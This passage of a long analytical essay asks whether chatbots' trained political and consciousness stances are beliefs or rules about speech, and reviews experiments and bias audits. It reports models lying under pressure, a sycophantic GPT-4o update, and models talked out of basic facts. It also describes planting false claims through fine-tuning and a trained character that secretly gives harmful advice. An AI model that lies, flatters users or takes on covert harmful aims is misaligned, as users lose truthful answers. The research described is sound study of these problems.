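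The two chatbots might describe the abortion debate in nearly identical words. If a user then asks each whether it has an opinion, one may say no and the other may say yes but decline to share it. Training can produce either reply, and one of them could easily be false. For example, Claude's reply would be false if it said it had a view it wouldn't share but had nothing like a settled view on the question.

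Outside these contested questions, Anthropic hopes that Claude will hold its values as its own. It explains its reasons at length, hoping Claude will agree with them, and argues that values shaped by training can still be Claude's own, because everyone's character comes from somewhere. Anthropic also admits that Claude's agreement is weak evidence that the constitution is right, since Claude was trained on it.

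So the belief reading roughly describes what Anthropic aims for with honesty and care for other people, while the speech-rule reading better describes its treatment of abortion. Whether training can produce anything like a belief is a question for experiments. But the documents show that a single developer can want different things for different positions, so the four readings shouldn't be treated as rival accounts of everything a chatbot says.

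### Consciousness

Both developers want their chatbots to treat machine consciousness as an open question, but they defend this differently. Under the Spec, both "Yes, I am conscious" and "No, I am not conscious" are violations. OpenAI calls its preferred answer a "practical choice". It favors this answer because it thinks it reflects the current scientific consensus, offers users a safer introduction to AI and is simple to remove for research.

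Only the first of these is a reason to think the answer is true, while the others are reasons for having the model give it. The last is especially hard to fit with belief. Nobody believes that a bridge is safe partly because the belief would be easy to drop later, but an engineer might well choose a working assumption for that reason. So OpenAI's attitude here looks like acceptance supported by some evidence.

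Anthropic relies more on evidence. Its constitution gives considerations for and against Claude's being conscious and leaves the question unresolved. Anthropic says it could train Claude to confidently deny being conscious, but it doesn't think the evidence supports that much confidence. It also doesn't treat Claude's reports about its own consciousness as evidence either way, unless someone finds a method to remove the influence of training. Claude learned from human writing about consciousness and from documents like the constitution, so it might make the same reports whether or not it was conscious.

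Ars Technica reported in January 2026 that the constitution wasn't meant to imply any company position on the question. Anthropic answers neither yes nor no, so the text supports this if a position means an answer. But Anthropic does take the position that the evidence is too weak for a confident denial, and many scientists and philosophers would disagree. When Claude tells a user that the question is open, it is expressing a claim that its developer argues for in public, so the spokesperson reading fits reasonably well.

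It fits the question of Claude's consciousness better than it fits abortion. Anthropic has reasons for thinking that the evidence about Claude is inconclusive, and it would presumably change the text if someone found a reliable test. On abortion, Anthropic asks Claude only to keep quiet. Since Anthropic disregards Claude's reports about its own consciousness, a user who wants to know whether Claude is conscious can learn more from Anthropic's reasons than from asking Claude.

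### Positions that governments want

Developers don't choose all of these positions freely. In July 2025 President Trump signed an executive order, "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government", that tells federal agencies to buy only language models that meet two principles, truth-seeking and ideological neutrality. Under the second, developers must not intentionally build partisan or ideological judgments into a model's answers unless the user's prompt calls for them or the user can readily see them. In December 2025 the White House budget office told agencies how to put the principles into their contracts.

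The order gives diversity, equity and inclusion as an example of an ideological dogma. A critic could fairly call this a partisan judgment in a rule against partisan judgments. OpenAI had the same difficulty with slavery and taxes, since somebody has to decide which claims are ideology before anyone can be neutral about them.

The order covers what the government buys, not the chatbots that the public uses. But training a separate model for one customer is expensive, so a developer might reasonably prefer one neutral model for everybody. Government contracts would then be another reason for neutrality. They can't be OpenAI's original reason, because OpenAI had already told its models to default to objectivity in February 2025, five months before the order. They could still become a reason to keep that rule.

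China's government goes much further. Its interim measures on generative AI, in force since August 2023, require services offered to the public to uphold "core socialist values". They prohibit content that incites subversion of state power or undermines national unity. A provider that discovers illegal output must stop it and correct the problem, for instance by training the model further. The measures also make the provider responsible as the producer of the content.

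Suppose a Chinese company's chatbot tells a user that Taiwan has always been part of China. The chatbot would say this whether the company's engineers believed it, doubted it or had never thought about it. The state chose the position and the company put it into the model. In Goffman's terms, the law makes the company the principal, the party committed to the words, although the company may have had no say in them. The company's attitude looks like acceptance under pressure, but it might not amount to acceptance if the company never reasons from the claim and only makes sure that its chatbot repeats it.

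A user can't see any of this in the answer. OpenAI has a rule for its own models that would help. Where local law requires a model to leave something out, the model must tell the user in each response what type of information is missing and why. It must also identify anything it added for legal reasons. The notice lets the user distinguish an omission required by law from one that reflects the model's or OpenAI's opinion of what is important.

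### An institution that keeps quiet

In 1967, during the Vietnam War, a University of Chicago committee led by the law professor Harry Kalven wrote a report on institutional neutrality, now known as the Kalven Report. It concluded that the university should ordinarily take no collective position on the political and social issues of the day. It described the university as "the home and sponsor of critics" and said that criticism itself should come from individual professors and students.

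The committee's reason closely fits Gilbert's account of groups. It argued that a university cannot reach a collective position without inhibiting the freedom to dissent on which the university depends. On Gilbert's account, if the members of a university were jointly committed to the view that the war was wrong, a professor who defended the war would have to mark her opinion as merely personal, and her colleagues would have some standing to rebuke her. A university can avoid this by not forming a collective view.

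Chicago's neutrality about the Vietnam War was therefore a rule about institutional speech, and the university neither believed nor accepted anything about the war. But the rule rested on a claim about what universities are for, which the committee believed and argued for. OpenAI's neutrality about abortion has the same structure, but it rests on a claim about what assistants are for.

The comparison fails on who is free to speak. If the developer corresponds to the university and the model to one of its professors, then by the committee's reasoning, the developer should stay quiet and the model should be free to say what it thinks. OpenAI and Anthropic do roughly the reverse, restricting the chatbot under neutrality rules that leave the company free to speak.

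The university analogy works better if the users correspond to the professors, because OpenAI also wants to leave people room to form their own opinions. But users aren't members of ChatGPT, and they wouldn't be committed to a view just because the chatbot stated it. A user who disagreed could stop using it, while a professor who disagreed with her university would still have to work there. The case for a neutral chatbot therefore has to depend on its influence rather than on protecting members from a collective view. One chatbot answers millions of people, and many of them may not notice that they are all getting the same opinion. That argument would apply equally whether or not the chatbot has beliefs.

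The Kalven committee also allowed exceptions. A university could speak when something threatened its mission of free inquiry, and it couldn't avoid taking some positions when it acted as a property owner or awarded honors. A developer is in a similar situation when it decides what its chatbot will refuse to write or which moral questions it will treat as settled. Even if the developer declines to tell users what it thinks about abortion, it has to decide when training a model what the model will do when a user asks.

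## Experiments on whether a trained stance works like a belief

A model's answer to a direct question can't show whether training gave it a belief, a premise to reason from or only a habit of wording, so researchers have tested this indirectly. They have predicted a model's choices from its other answers, argued with it, put it under pressure and examined the numbers the network computes as it writes. Most of these experiments tested factual claims, such as the right temperature for baking a cake, so the results may not carry over to a stance like neutrality on abortion.

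### Predicting one answer from another

If Rudolfo the alien tax lawyer has beliefs because of how he behaves, then knowing his beliefs should help people predict his actions. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, tested whether this holds for language models. They gave a model a patient's basic medical and demographic details and asked 16 questions about whether the patient had chronic kidney disease. One asked for a probability, two for rougher ratings and 13 for a yes-or-no decision. Some of the decisions were bets. A bet that wins two points if the patient is ill and loses one if not is worth taking when the probability of illness is above one in three. Other questions posed the same choice in different words, such as by making it twice as bad to miss a sick patient as to test a healthy one.

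The researchers did this for 500 patients. They did the same for 500 cases from Werewolf, a game in which players try to work out who is secretly the werewolf, and for 500 pairs of conditions from social science experiments, where the model had to predict which condition would have the higher average result.

They then assumed that a single number z between 0 and 1, the model's degree of belief, lay behind all 16 answers in a case. For each yes-or-no question they used the formula

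logit Pr(yes) = α + β · logit(z), with β > 0,

where logit(p) is the logarithm of the odds p/(1 − p), and α and β are fixed for each question. The formula is restrictive, because the chance of a "yes" can only rise as z rises. If a model's answers to the 16 questions had little to do with one another, no single number could reproduce them.

To check this in nine models, Smolin and Wilder estimated z from the three probability answers alone and used it to predict the 13 decisions in new cases, then did the reverse. For the most capable models, the predictions put cases in the right order 80 to 95 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing, and accounted for 60 to 90 percent of the variation in the answers. Small models did much worse. They were also often less willing to take a bet than to make the same choice worded differently. This inconsistency largely disappeared in the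 strongest models. Using two hidden numbers instead of one didn't improve the predictions.

This is good evidence that capable models don't only follow rules about what to say, at least on questions of fact. A rule for talking about kidney disease wouldn't explain why the model's bets match its stated probabilities. The result also bears on a problem for the model-acceptance reading. Adopting a premise for a purpose seems to require some belief about the purpose. A model that has something like a belief about a patient might also have one about what its instructions require, though Smolin and Wilder didn't test that.

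They acknowledge that a skeptic could accept all their results and still deny that models have beliefs. A more important limitation here is that the model formed its view of each patient from the details it was given, and nobody had trained it to reach a particular verdict. The method could work for a mandated position on the climate, because one can bet on next decade's temperatures, but it is hard to see how it would work for abortion, since no event would settle a bet on whether abortion is wrong.

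The researchers also tested how much of a model's belief is stable across conversations and how much arises within a single one. They had two of the models reason about the same case five separate times and asked for a probability five times after each attempt. About half of the variation in the answers came from which line of reasoning the model had followed. A position instilled by fine-tuning should vary much less between conversations, and the same method could test this.

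### Planting a claim and testing how deep it goes

Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, gave models false claims and measured how far each claim spread. They used 24 claims of varying plausibility. One was that Indonesia had withdrawn its application to join the BRICS group of countries, an event set after the model's training text ended. Another was that gravity weakens with the cube of distance instead of the square.

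The researchers planted the claims in Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta, in three ways. They gave it a system prompt, the most convincing of 20 that another model had written for each claim. They directly edited the parts of the network that seemed to store the fact, but this worked badly throughout. They also fine-tuned it on 40,000 artificial documents that treated the claim as true, such as news articles and textbook pages, mixed with 40,000 ordinary web pages.

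Some of their tests worked like the question about the vineyard. They taught a model that people bake cakes at 450°F, when the usual temperature is 350°F. Then, without mentioning the temperature, they asked it to write software for a smart oven or to estimate what bakeries spend on maintaining their equipment. Except for the most absurd ones, the false claims generally affected this sort of work, whether they came from a system prompt or from documents.

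The difference appeared when the researchers told each model that it had just been trained on something false and should answer from common sense and first principles. The prompted models often dropped the claim, while the models trained on documents mostly kept it. Those models also kept the claim through four rounds of debate with another model that pointed out contradictions, and they often tried to persuade their opponent.

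Much like the lawyer, the prompted model worked from the premise while the instruction applied and gave it up when asked what it actually believed. The model trained on documents was more like someone who learned a falsehood from textbooks she had no reason to doubt. We would say she believes it, even though someone else decided what went into the textbooks.

Implausible claims took hold less deeply. The model that had learned the wrong law of gravity used it to solve physics problems but identified it as an error when asked what was wrong with a text that stated it. Longer reasoning, though, hardly weakened the planted claims. A different model recalled that 350°F was the common advice, considered both temperatures and still decided on 450°F. This is a mixed result for the belief reading, because beliefs should last but also respond to evidence, and this one seems too resistant to it.

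Slocum and colleagues also trained a probe, a simple classifier that takes as input the numbers a network computes while processing text, to tell ordinary true statements from false ones. It mostly classed the planted claims as true and the real facts as false. It did so for prompted claims as well as for claims from documents, although the two held up very differently under challenge. This kind of probe therefore can't distinguish a belief from a premise that the model has temporarily adopted.

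In a stricter test, they planted 20 false and 20 true claims in a smaller model and searched for anything that would distinguish the false ones from the true ones. They could identify most of the false claims but not the most plausible ones, which included every claim about events after the end of the training text. The model seemed to represent some planted claims a little like hypothetical scenarios, which would be closer to acceptance. But the researchers suspect that the probe partly relied on quirks of the artificial documents, which use more words of surprise than ordinary web pages.

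The experiments didn't cover moral claims. "Reasonable people disagree about abortion" contradicts nothing in a model's training text, so it might be as easy to plant as the claim about Indonesia. That may not be true of "assistants shouldn't take sides", which is a claim about what ought to happen and has fewer consequences that a test could check. The position may also be shallower if a developer only rewards neutral answers instead of training the model on documents.

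Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues (2025), in *Open Character Training*, come closer to what developers do when they shape a chatbot's personality. They wrote about ten first-person statements for each of 11 characters, including a sarcastic one, a loving one and one that secretly gives harmful advice. They trained three small open models to prefer in-character answers, then had each model write about itself and talk to itself, and trained it further on that text.

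To test whether the character was more than role-play, the researchers told the models to drop any role and respond in a way true to their real identity. A classifier then guessed the character from the reply. Characters set by a system prompt were often replaced by a generic helpful assistant, while trained characters lasted best on average. In another test, the original model wrote the first reply in a conversation, and the trained model had to continue when the user said "Tell me more." On a scale from 0 to 1, the classifier scored 0.95, 0.86 and 0.95 for the three models after the full training, but 0.79, 0.66 and 0.84 without the training stage in which the model writes about itself.

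This is evidence that fine-tuning can change a model's default behavior, and that the change lasts in a way instructions don't, but it is weaker evidence about belief. When a user asked where to buy steroids, every character refused, and only the manner of refusal differed. A Scottish accent also survives a request to speak naturally, but an accent isn't a belief. The loving character, or one devoted to human flourishing, is more like a set of values, but the classifier measured whether the model sounded like that character, not what it concluded.

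### What models do under pressure

People sometimes contradict their beliefs when they have something to gain. Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *The MASK Benchmark*, tested whether 30 language models do the same. They collected 1,500 situations that give a model a reason to state something false, such as having to write a press statement. For each situation, they also asked the model neutrally about the same fact three times, and added two indirect questions if the fact had a yes-or-no answer. They credited the model with a belief only when these answers agreed, and counted a lie when its statement under pressure contradicted that belief.

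Among the leading models of early 2025, Grok 2 lied in 63 percent of the situations, GPT-4o in 44.5 percent and Claude 3.7 Sonnet in 26.6 percent. Larger models gave consistent neutral answers more often, but they weren't more honest. Ren and colleagues asked GPT-4o afterwards, outside its role, whether what it had written was true. Its answers matched the researchers' verdict 83.6 percent of the time.

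In these cases the model looks very much like a press officer who issues a denial she knows to be false. It gives the instructed statement in the situation it was meant for, but answers a neutral question differently. This supports the view that the statement belongs to whoever gave the instruction, and that the model has something like a belief of its own that the statement contradicts.

The method doesn't work for a position that came from fine-tuning. It treats the model's answer to a neutral question as its belief, but the developer trained the model how to answer neutral questions about abortion. The benchmark also leaves out contested questions because the researchers wanted facts they could verify.

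Sokol, Ganapini and Chawla (2026), in *Do LLMs have core beliefs?*, tried to talk models out of five facts, including that the Earth is round and that 2 + 2 = 4. They tested eight models in October 2025 and eight successors in February 2026. In each conversation they made 20 challenges in a row without offering any evidence against the fact itself. Some appealed to friendship, while others argued that the model couldn't check its sources or used its earlier concessions against it. They repeated each conversation five times.

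Every model gave way, either by endorsing the falsehood or by suspending judgment. The older models usually did so within three to eight turns. A DeepSeek model agreed that the Earth is flat after the user asked it to be vulnerable and take a risk. Some of the newer models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2, resisted appeals to friendship but eventually gave way to the argument that their confidence was only a statistical product of their training text.

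Sokol and colleagues conclude that these facts didn't work as core beliefs for the models, meaning beliefs so central that people keep them even when they can't answer an objection. That may be too strong. They counted a model as giving way if it did so in just one of the five runs, treated suspending judgment the same as endorsing the falsehood, and ran no human comparison. A philosophy student may admit in a seminar that she can't prove she isn't dreaming, yet still believe she's awake. The researchers say a model might likewise be going along with the user without saying so.

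Slocum and colleagues' model defended a false baking temperature through four rounds of debate, but its test was quite different. It faced contradictions about a specific claim, while the other models faced 20 turns of flattery and skepticism about knowledge in general. The comparison therefore doesn't show that a planted claim is more deeply held than arithmetic. If a user talks a chatbot out of neutrality on abortion, this alone wouldn't show that neutrality was a shallow rule, since a persistent user can get some models to drop arithmetic too.

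In *Measuring Political Stance and Consistency in Large Language Models*, Alali, Maasfeh and colleagues (2026) found that prompting could change some of the models' political stances but not others. No technique they tried changed the models' stances on the blockade of Qatar or the oppression of Palestinians. On disputes between countries with different languages, models tended to side with the country whose language the question was in. Switching sides with the language looks more like guessing what the audience expects than holding a belief, or even following a policy.

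### Looking for a view beneath the stated one

If neutrality is only a rule about what to say, or a premise the model accepts against its own leanings, the model might have a different political view underneath. In *Linear Representations of Political Perspective Emerge in Large Language Models*, Kim, Evans and Schein (2025) asked three open models for a statement by each of 552 American politicians, nearly all members of the 2019–2021 Congress. They then trained probes on the models' internal activations to predict each politician's position on a liberal-to-conservative scale derived from voting records. The probes were highly accurate for politicians they hadn't been trained on, and they also predicted the slant of news outlets when the models imitated those outlets. The researchers could make a model's writing more liberal or more conservative by changing the activations that the probes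 had identified.

The models clearly represent how positions in American politics relate to one another, but that doesn't show which positions they hold themselves. A political scientist can place every senator on the same scale and write a convincing speech for any of them without revealing her own politics. *Large Language Models as Implicit Sociological Models* (2026) interprets findings of this kind in much the same way. It describes a model as linking a context, such as details about a person, to the beliefs and choices that would be plausible in that context.

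In *The Neutral Mask*, Tam (2026) asked what happens to this structure when a developer trains a model to be a polite assistant. She compared Llama 3.1 8B before and after that training. Her probe, trained on 190,491 tweets by members of Congress, ranked a Republican tweet above a Democratic one about 94 percent of the time. She then gave both versions of the model 84 unfinished sentences, such as "Abortion access in America should be...", and scored each with the probe.

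The earlier version's scores ranged from −0.5 to 1.25, while the trained version's ranged from about −0.01 to 0.39. The earlier version wrote that abortion access should be "a right, not a privilege", while the trained one called it a complex and sensitive topic and listed arguments on both sides. Tam also found five features inside the network that reacted to recognizable partisan talking points and were sometimes active in the earlier version but never in the trained one. She concludes that training cut the connection between the model's partisan structure and its answers without removing the structure. Something that guessed a user's politics and amplified them could therefore bring partisan answers back.

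Her examples show no sign that training covered up a single hidden opinion, although her title suggests a face behind the mask. The untrained version supported abortion access and then called Medicare for All "a disaster for the American people". It completed a sentence about the conservative Heritage Foundation in the Foundation's own voice, and one about the ACLU, a civil liberties group, in the ACLU's. It seems to have written whatever the likely author of each sentence would write, so training replaced many voices with one.

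The probe's scores are also hard to read as opinions. Tam trained the probe on the finished assistant, and she warns that its scores for the earlier version may not mean the same thing. Even the assistant's scores clustered slightly on the Republican side, although its answers were balanced. Hu, Yang and colleagues point out in *Fine-Grained Interpretation of Political Opinions in Large Language Models* that a single left-right scale can confuse different ideas, and they probe several political dimensions instead.

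Many earlier studies found that chatbots lean left. Tam suggests that this may come from the format, since a questionnaire that allows only "agree" or "disagree" leaves no room for a balanced answer. This seems plausible, but grading an essay also forces a choice, so a lean that appears only when the model must choose could still affect the grade.

Bai and colleagues (2025) found this sort of gap in social stereotypes. They tested eight models that avoid stating stereotypes outright, using a version of the word association tests that psychologists give to people. The models still made stereotyped associations, such as linking men with science, and showed similar biases when choosing between people. Like the university that underpays women, such a model behaves in ways its statements don't reflect. Its official view may be only a rule about speech, or the model could accept that view while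 something else influences its choices, as Soter's account would predict for a person. Even in humans, psychologists disagree about whether such associations are beliefs.

Statements about consciousness are the hardest to test. Berg and colleagues (2025) prompted GPT, Claude and Gemini models to attend continuously to their own processing, and the models frequently described having experiences. In an open model, suppressing internal features related to deception and role-play made these claims more common, and strengthening the features made them rarer. One interpretation is that models' usual denial of experience is a trained performance.

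But the prompt itself may have produced the claims, because human writing that dwells on its own awareness tends to describe experiences. The researchers' interpretation also depends on what the internal features do. A feature that is active during deception may also be active during, for example, careful or guarded answers, so suppressing it might simply make the model less cautious. The experiment gives some reason to think that a denial of consciousness isn't firmly fixed, but a report that replaces it could be just as much a product of the training text.

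### The six contrasts applied to a model

The list of contrasts between belief and acceptance gives different results for positions that reach a model in different ways.

| Contrast | What the experiments found | Closer to |
|---|---|---|
| Relation to the will | A prompted claim comes and goes with the instruction. A model can't easily drop a claim that it learned from documents, even when told to. | Acceptance for prompts, belief for training |
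| Aim | Nobody has measured this. Developers train models both to be accurate and to be useful. | Unclear |
| What shapes it | Models took on claims from documents that looked like evidence, but some also gave up basic facts without any evidence against them. | Mixed |
| Integration with other views | Planted claims affected software and estimates. The most implausible ones clashed with the model's other answers. | Belief, for plausible facts |
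| Context | Trained claims and characters held up in more settings than prompted ones. Some political stances changed with the language of the question. | Depends on the position |
| Degrees | One degree of belief predicted bets and decisions about facts. Nobody has tried this with a mandated moral position. | Belief, for facts |

The row about the will counts against the view that the model accepts its fine-tuned positions, since the model doesn't choose them. But this doesn't show that the model believes them, because habits are involuntary too.

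For factual claims, the table mostly supports the view that a position given in a system prompt works like an acceptance, while one learned from enough varied training text can work like a belief. There is less evidence about moral and political positions, and it is less consistent.

### The missing experiment

No published study seems to have trained a model to take a neutral or official stance and then tested how deeply the model holds it. Tam comes closest, but she compared a small 2024 model before and after all of its assistant training, which had many aims besides political balance. Slocum and colleagues instead planted factual claims in models, and Maiya and colleagues trained models to have particular characters.

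A study of whether a trained stance works like a belief looks feasible with open models. Researchers could give one copy of a model a system prompt requiring neutrality on abortion, reward a second for neutral answers, and train a third on documents explaining why assistants should stay neutral. They could then have each copy grade matched essays for and against legal abortion, with and without instructions to drop the policy, and compare the grades with the original model's. To see whether the stance responds to reasons, they could show the copies evidence against the case for neutrality.

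Some results would point to one reading more than the others.

| Reading | What would favor it | What researchers have observed |
|---|---|---|
| Spokesperson | The model states whatever line its developer or deployer sets, and changes it when they do, whether or not the evidence has changed. | Models under pressure often state falsehoods that contradict their neutral answers. Experiments on a model can't by themselves show whose position it states. |
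| Model-acceptance | The position guides related tasks while the policy applies and lapses when it doesn't, and some other leaning remains. | False claims in system prompts largely work this way. Nobody has shown it for a fine-tuned stance. |
| Belief | The position affects tasks in which nobody mentions it, fits the model's other answers and survives pressure but not good evidence. | Plausible false facts learned from documents affect other tasks and survive pressure, but they may resist good arguments too. Nobody has tested moral positions. |
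| Speech-rule | The position appears in answers to direct questions and has no reliable effect elsewhere. | Models that avoid stating stereotypes still show them in associations and choices. One small model gives balanced answers while keeping its partisan structure, though nobody checked how it grades essays. |

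## How deployed models keep to or depart from set positions

Nobody has yet tested how deeply a model holds a trained neutral stance, but it is easier to check whether released models take the stances their developers set. OpenAI tells readers to expect some failures. The Model Spec usually describes behavior OpenAI hopes to reach within about three months, so a released model's training may lag behind the text. Training can also teach the wrong thing by accident, and it can't cover every situation users bring up.

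*SpecEval* (Ahmed, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) mentions one such accident. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o more inclined to flatter users and agree with them, although the Spec opposes such sycophancy. OpenAI blamed the way it had weighted different kinds of feedback. If the updated chatbot called a user's bad business plan brilliant, the praise came from OpenAI's training, but nobody at OpenAI thought the plan was brilliant.

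When OpenAI finds a mismatch like this, it may correct the model or change the Spec. If it changes the Spec, the company adopts what its chatbot already does, whereas on the spokesperson reading the company's position comes first. Press officers occasionally make policy this way too, when their employer finds it easier to adopt a remark than to withdraw it.

### Checking models against the documents

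Ahmed and colleagues proposed a minimum standard, three-way consistency, under which a developer's model should follow the developer's own document, at least when the same model judges whether it does. They divided three documents into separate statements: 46 from OpenAI's Model Spec, 49 from the constitution that Anthropic published in 2023, and 23 from rules that Google's researchers wrote in 2022 for Sparrow, an earlier chatbot.

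GPT-4.1 then invented situations to test each statement. For a statement about being "rationally optimistic", one situation was a student who had failed an exam and wanted encouragement. Over several rounds, GPT-4.1 wrote questions for each situation and rated how well they tested the statement. The researchers kept 20 questions per statement, 2,360 in all, and checked a small sample by hand. They put the questions to 16 models from six companies, and judge models marked whether each answer followed the statement.

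Anthropic's models followed Anthropic's document 82 percent of the time, OpenAI's models followed OpenAI's document 76 percent of the time, and Google's models followed the Sparrow rules 64 percent of the time. Google's score is hard to interpret because the researchers tested Gemini models against rules written for a different chatbot. GPT-4.1 scored 79 percent on the Model Spec overall but lower on some important statements, including the one about avoiding political manipulation. The researchers chose questions that would draw out both good and bad answers, so these figures don't measure how often models break their rules in ordinary use.

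Ahmed and colleagues also compared models with other companies' documents, and they describe Anthropic's models as more compliant overall with OpenAI's Spec. The exception was OpenAI's rule about refusals, which asks for a short apology without a lecture, and on which Anthropic's models did badly. The overall result doesn't mean that Claude speaks for OpenAI. Much of what the two companies want is what any company would want from an assistant, just as two airlines' press officers will both say that safety comes first. A high score therefore doesn't show that the document caused the answers, or that a position in the answers belongs to the company that wrote it down.

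The audit is even less informative about companies without such a document. It included models from Meta and from the Chinese companies DeepSeek and Alibaba, but could only compare them with the American documents. It couldn't detect whether a Chinese model was following a position that China's government requires.

The judging also has problems. OpenAI's rule for dangerous situations required the model to disclaim expertise and give only generic advice. Almost every model scored badly on it, partly because the judges failed answers that explained how to perform CPR. Ahmed and colleagues think the rule was badly worded and that these answers served its purpose, which was to prevent harm. A company would probably thank an employee who gave CPR instructions despite such a rule.

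For OpenAI's own test, Guo, Wolfe and their colleagues wrote 596 short conversations, with help from GPT-5, to cover 225 requirements in the Spec. One sets up a "HaikuBot" that may reply only with a single haiku, and then a user asks for three. Each conversation comes with a note on what would count as compliance. GPT-5 Thinking, a version of GPT-5 that reasons at length before answering, grades each reply five times from 1 to 7, and the reply passes if the median grade is 6 or 7.

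GPT-4o passed 72 percent of the time, the reasoning model o3 80 percent, GPT-5 Instant 82 percent and GPT-5 Thinking 89 percent. Of the newer models, GPT-5.3 Instant reached 84 percent and GPT-5.4 Thinking 87 percent. GPT-5 Thinking, which scored highest, also did the grading. That may be a coincidence, since people checked the grading notes against sample answers, but a model that misreads a rule could easily misread it the same way when grading its own answers.

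Guo and Wolfe expected newer models to do better partly because OpenAI had revised the Spec since it trained the older ones. The spokesperson reading predicts this, since it implies that a model's answers should change when the developer's decisions do. But Guo and Wolfe also believe that newer models follow instructions better in general, and their totals don't separate the two causes. A better test would compare models on the few rules that OpenAI had reversed. They warn against taking the absolute scores too seriously, since the conversations are mostly simple and don't reflect how often each situation comes up.

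### When the document doesn't settle the answer

A model can keep to a set position only if its developer has set one. In *Stress-testing model specs reveals character differences among language models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) looked for places where a specification gives no guidance or contradicts itself. The project came from a fellowship program at Anthropic, working with the company Thinking Machines Lab. The researchers started with a list of 3,307 values that Claude had expressed in real conversations, generated more than 300,000 questions in which two of these values conflict, and put the questions to 12 models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI.

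One question was whether an internet company serving both rich cities and poor rural areas should charge poorer customers less. Claude Opus 4's answer strongly favored fairness in pricing, while GPT-4.1's stressed profitability. The researchers scored how strongly each answer favored a value, from 0 (strongly against) to 6 (strongly for), and measured disagreement by the spread of the 12 scores. At least two models differed meaningfully on more than 220,000 questions, and on more than 70,000 of those, some models favored the value while others opposed it.

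Zhang and colleagues also checked five OpenAI models against OpenAI's Spec. All five broke it between 5 and 13 times more often on questions where models disagreed most. Some of these questions exposed contradictions in the text. For example, the Spec tells models to assume that users mean well, but also to follow safety rules. If a user asks for risky information that a researcher might legitimately need, the model must either doubt the user or risk helping someone do harm. Zhang and colleagues say the models' choices in such cases seemed arbitrary rather than intentional or consistent.

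It is hard to call an arbitrary answer anybody's position. On Lackey's account, a spokesperson can commit her company to a claim it has never considered, as with disease X, but the tobacco company in that example had told her its general position. OpenAI seems to have given GPT-4.1 no position on rural internet prices. If the model would have given the opposite answer to a similar question, its answer would hardly count as a belief on the functional view either.

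Some patterns were more stable. Claude models put more weight than others on ethical responsibility, OpenAI's on efficiency, and Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok on emotional connection. A company's way of training may push its models toward certain values without anyone having decided on them, as in the case of the university that underpays women. Even if the developer's document is treated as the developer's position, the models may also have preferences that the document leaves out.

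The researchers warn that a model's initial training data and later training could also explain these differences. Their list of values came from Claude's conversations, and they mostly used Claude models as judges, so the comparison may favor distinctions that matter more to Anthropic. They also found that some models tried to steer voters toward particular candidates, which the researchers expect every developer's rules to forbid.

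### Testing for neutrality

OpenAI and Anthropic have each built a test for political bias. OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) describes a test of about 500 questions on 100 topics, with five versions of the question for each topic, ranging from angry liberal through neutral to angry conservative. GPT-5 Thinking scored the replies for five faults: dismissing the user's view, amplifying it, covering only one side, refusing without good reason to discuss politics, and what OpenAI calls personal political expression, in which the model presents a political opinion as its own.

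This measure penalizes "I think the border policy is cruel" but allows "critics call the border policy cruel" if the reply also covers the policy's defenders. A model with a firm opinion that it never voiced would score as well as one with no opinion. OpenAI is measuring whether the model keeps to a rule about speech, which is reasonable for a company that wants people to trust its product, but the result can't help decide between the readings that attribute an attitude to the model and the one that doesn't.

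Scores run from 0 to 1, and lower scores mean less bias. Among the older models, o3 scored worst at 0.138, and GPT-4o scored 0.107. OpenAI reports that the GPT-5 models scored about 30 percent lower, although even its own sample answers scored above zero. The most common forms of bias were personal opinions, one-sided coverage and amplification of the user's language. OpenAI also estimates that fewer than 0.01 percent of ChatGPT's replies in ordinary use show any political bias. That figure covers replies on all subjects. If one reply in a hundred concerned politics, 0.01 percent of all replies would be 1 percent of the political ones.

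The journalist Edwards (2025), in *OpenAI wants to stop ChatGPT from validating users’ political views*, objects that none of the five faults concerns accuracy. He thinks OpenAI is training ChatGPT to act less like an opinionated person and calling the result objectivity. He is right about personal expression, but one-sided coverage affects what a reply tells people as well as its manner. Still, a reply could describe both sides at equal length and be wrong about both.

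Edwards also suggests that much of the bias is flattery. Angry questions produced more biased replies than neutral ones, as they would if the model were agreeing with the user. But OpenAI found that strongly charged liberal questions affected its models more than conservative ones did, and flattery alone should affect both equally. Either the models are slightly more inclined to agree with liberals, or the liberal questions were more provocative. OpenAI's scores don't show which.

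*Measuring political bias in Claude* (Anthropic, 2025) describes a test that compares a model's replies to paired requests, such as one to argue for Democratic health policy and one to argue for Republican health policy. The test has 1,350 pairs on 150 topics. A model scores badly if it writes three careful paragraphs for one side and a few bullet points for the other. Claude Sonnet 4.5 graded all the replies.

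| Model | Even-handed pairs | Did the model have a system prompt? |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97% | No |
| Grok 4 | 96% | Yes |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 95% | Yes |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 94% | Yes |
| GPT-5 | 89% | No |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 66% | Yes |

The last column matters because Claude's system prompt tells it to be even-handed, and Anthropic has found that system prompts can change the results noticeably. GPT-5's lower score might be partly due to the lack of a system prompt.

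These results are better evidence about the speech-rule reading than answers to a direct question about abortion would be, because a model with only a rule against stating opinions could still write better essays for the side it favored. Most of the models rarely did so on this test, so their neutrality extends to some tasks in which nobody asks for their opinion. But Anthropic also trains Claude to be even-handed, so the test may mostly cover behavior that Anthropic had already taught. It also doesn't include the harder case in which a teacher asks the model to grade someone else's argument.

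The newest scores are in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which are one model with different safeguards. Without a system prompt, Mythos 5.1 was even-handed on 98.3 percent of pairs, compared with 94.9 percent for Mythos 5. Most of the gain came from requests for funny political stories and for help persuading the user of a position. Mythos 5.1 also refused 2.1 percent of political requests, down from 5.1 percent for Mythos 5. Since the model had no instructions, its even-handedness must come from training, and the evidence about planted claims suggests that this would make it more lasting than a prompted stance.

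OpenAI began its test with American English and Anthropic focused its test on American politics, so neither test could reliably detect models that switch sides depending on the language of the question, as Alali and colleagues observed.

### Grading by models

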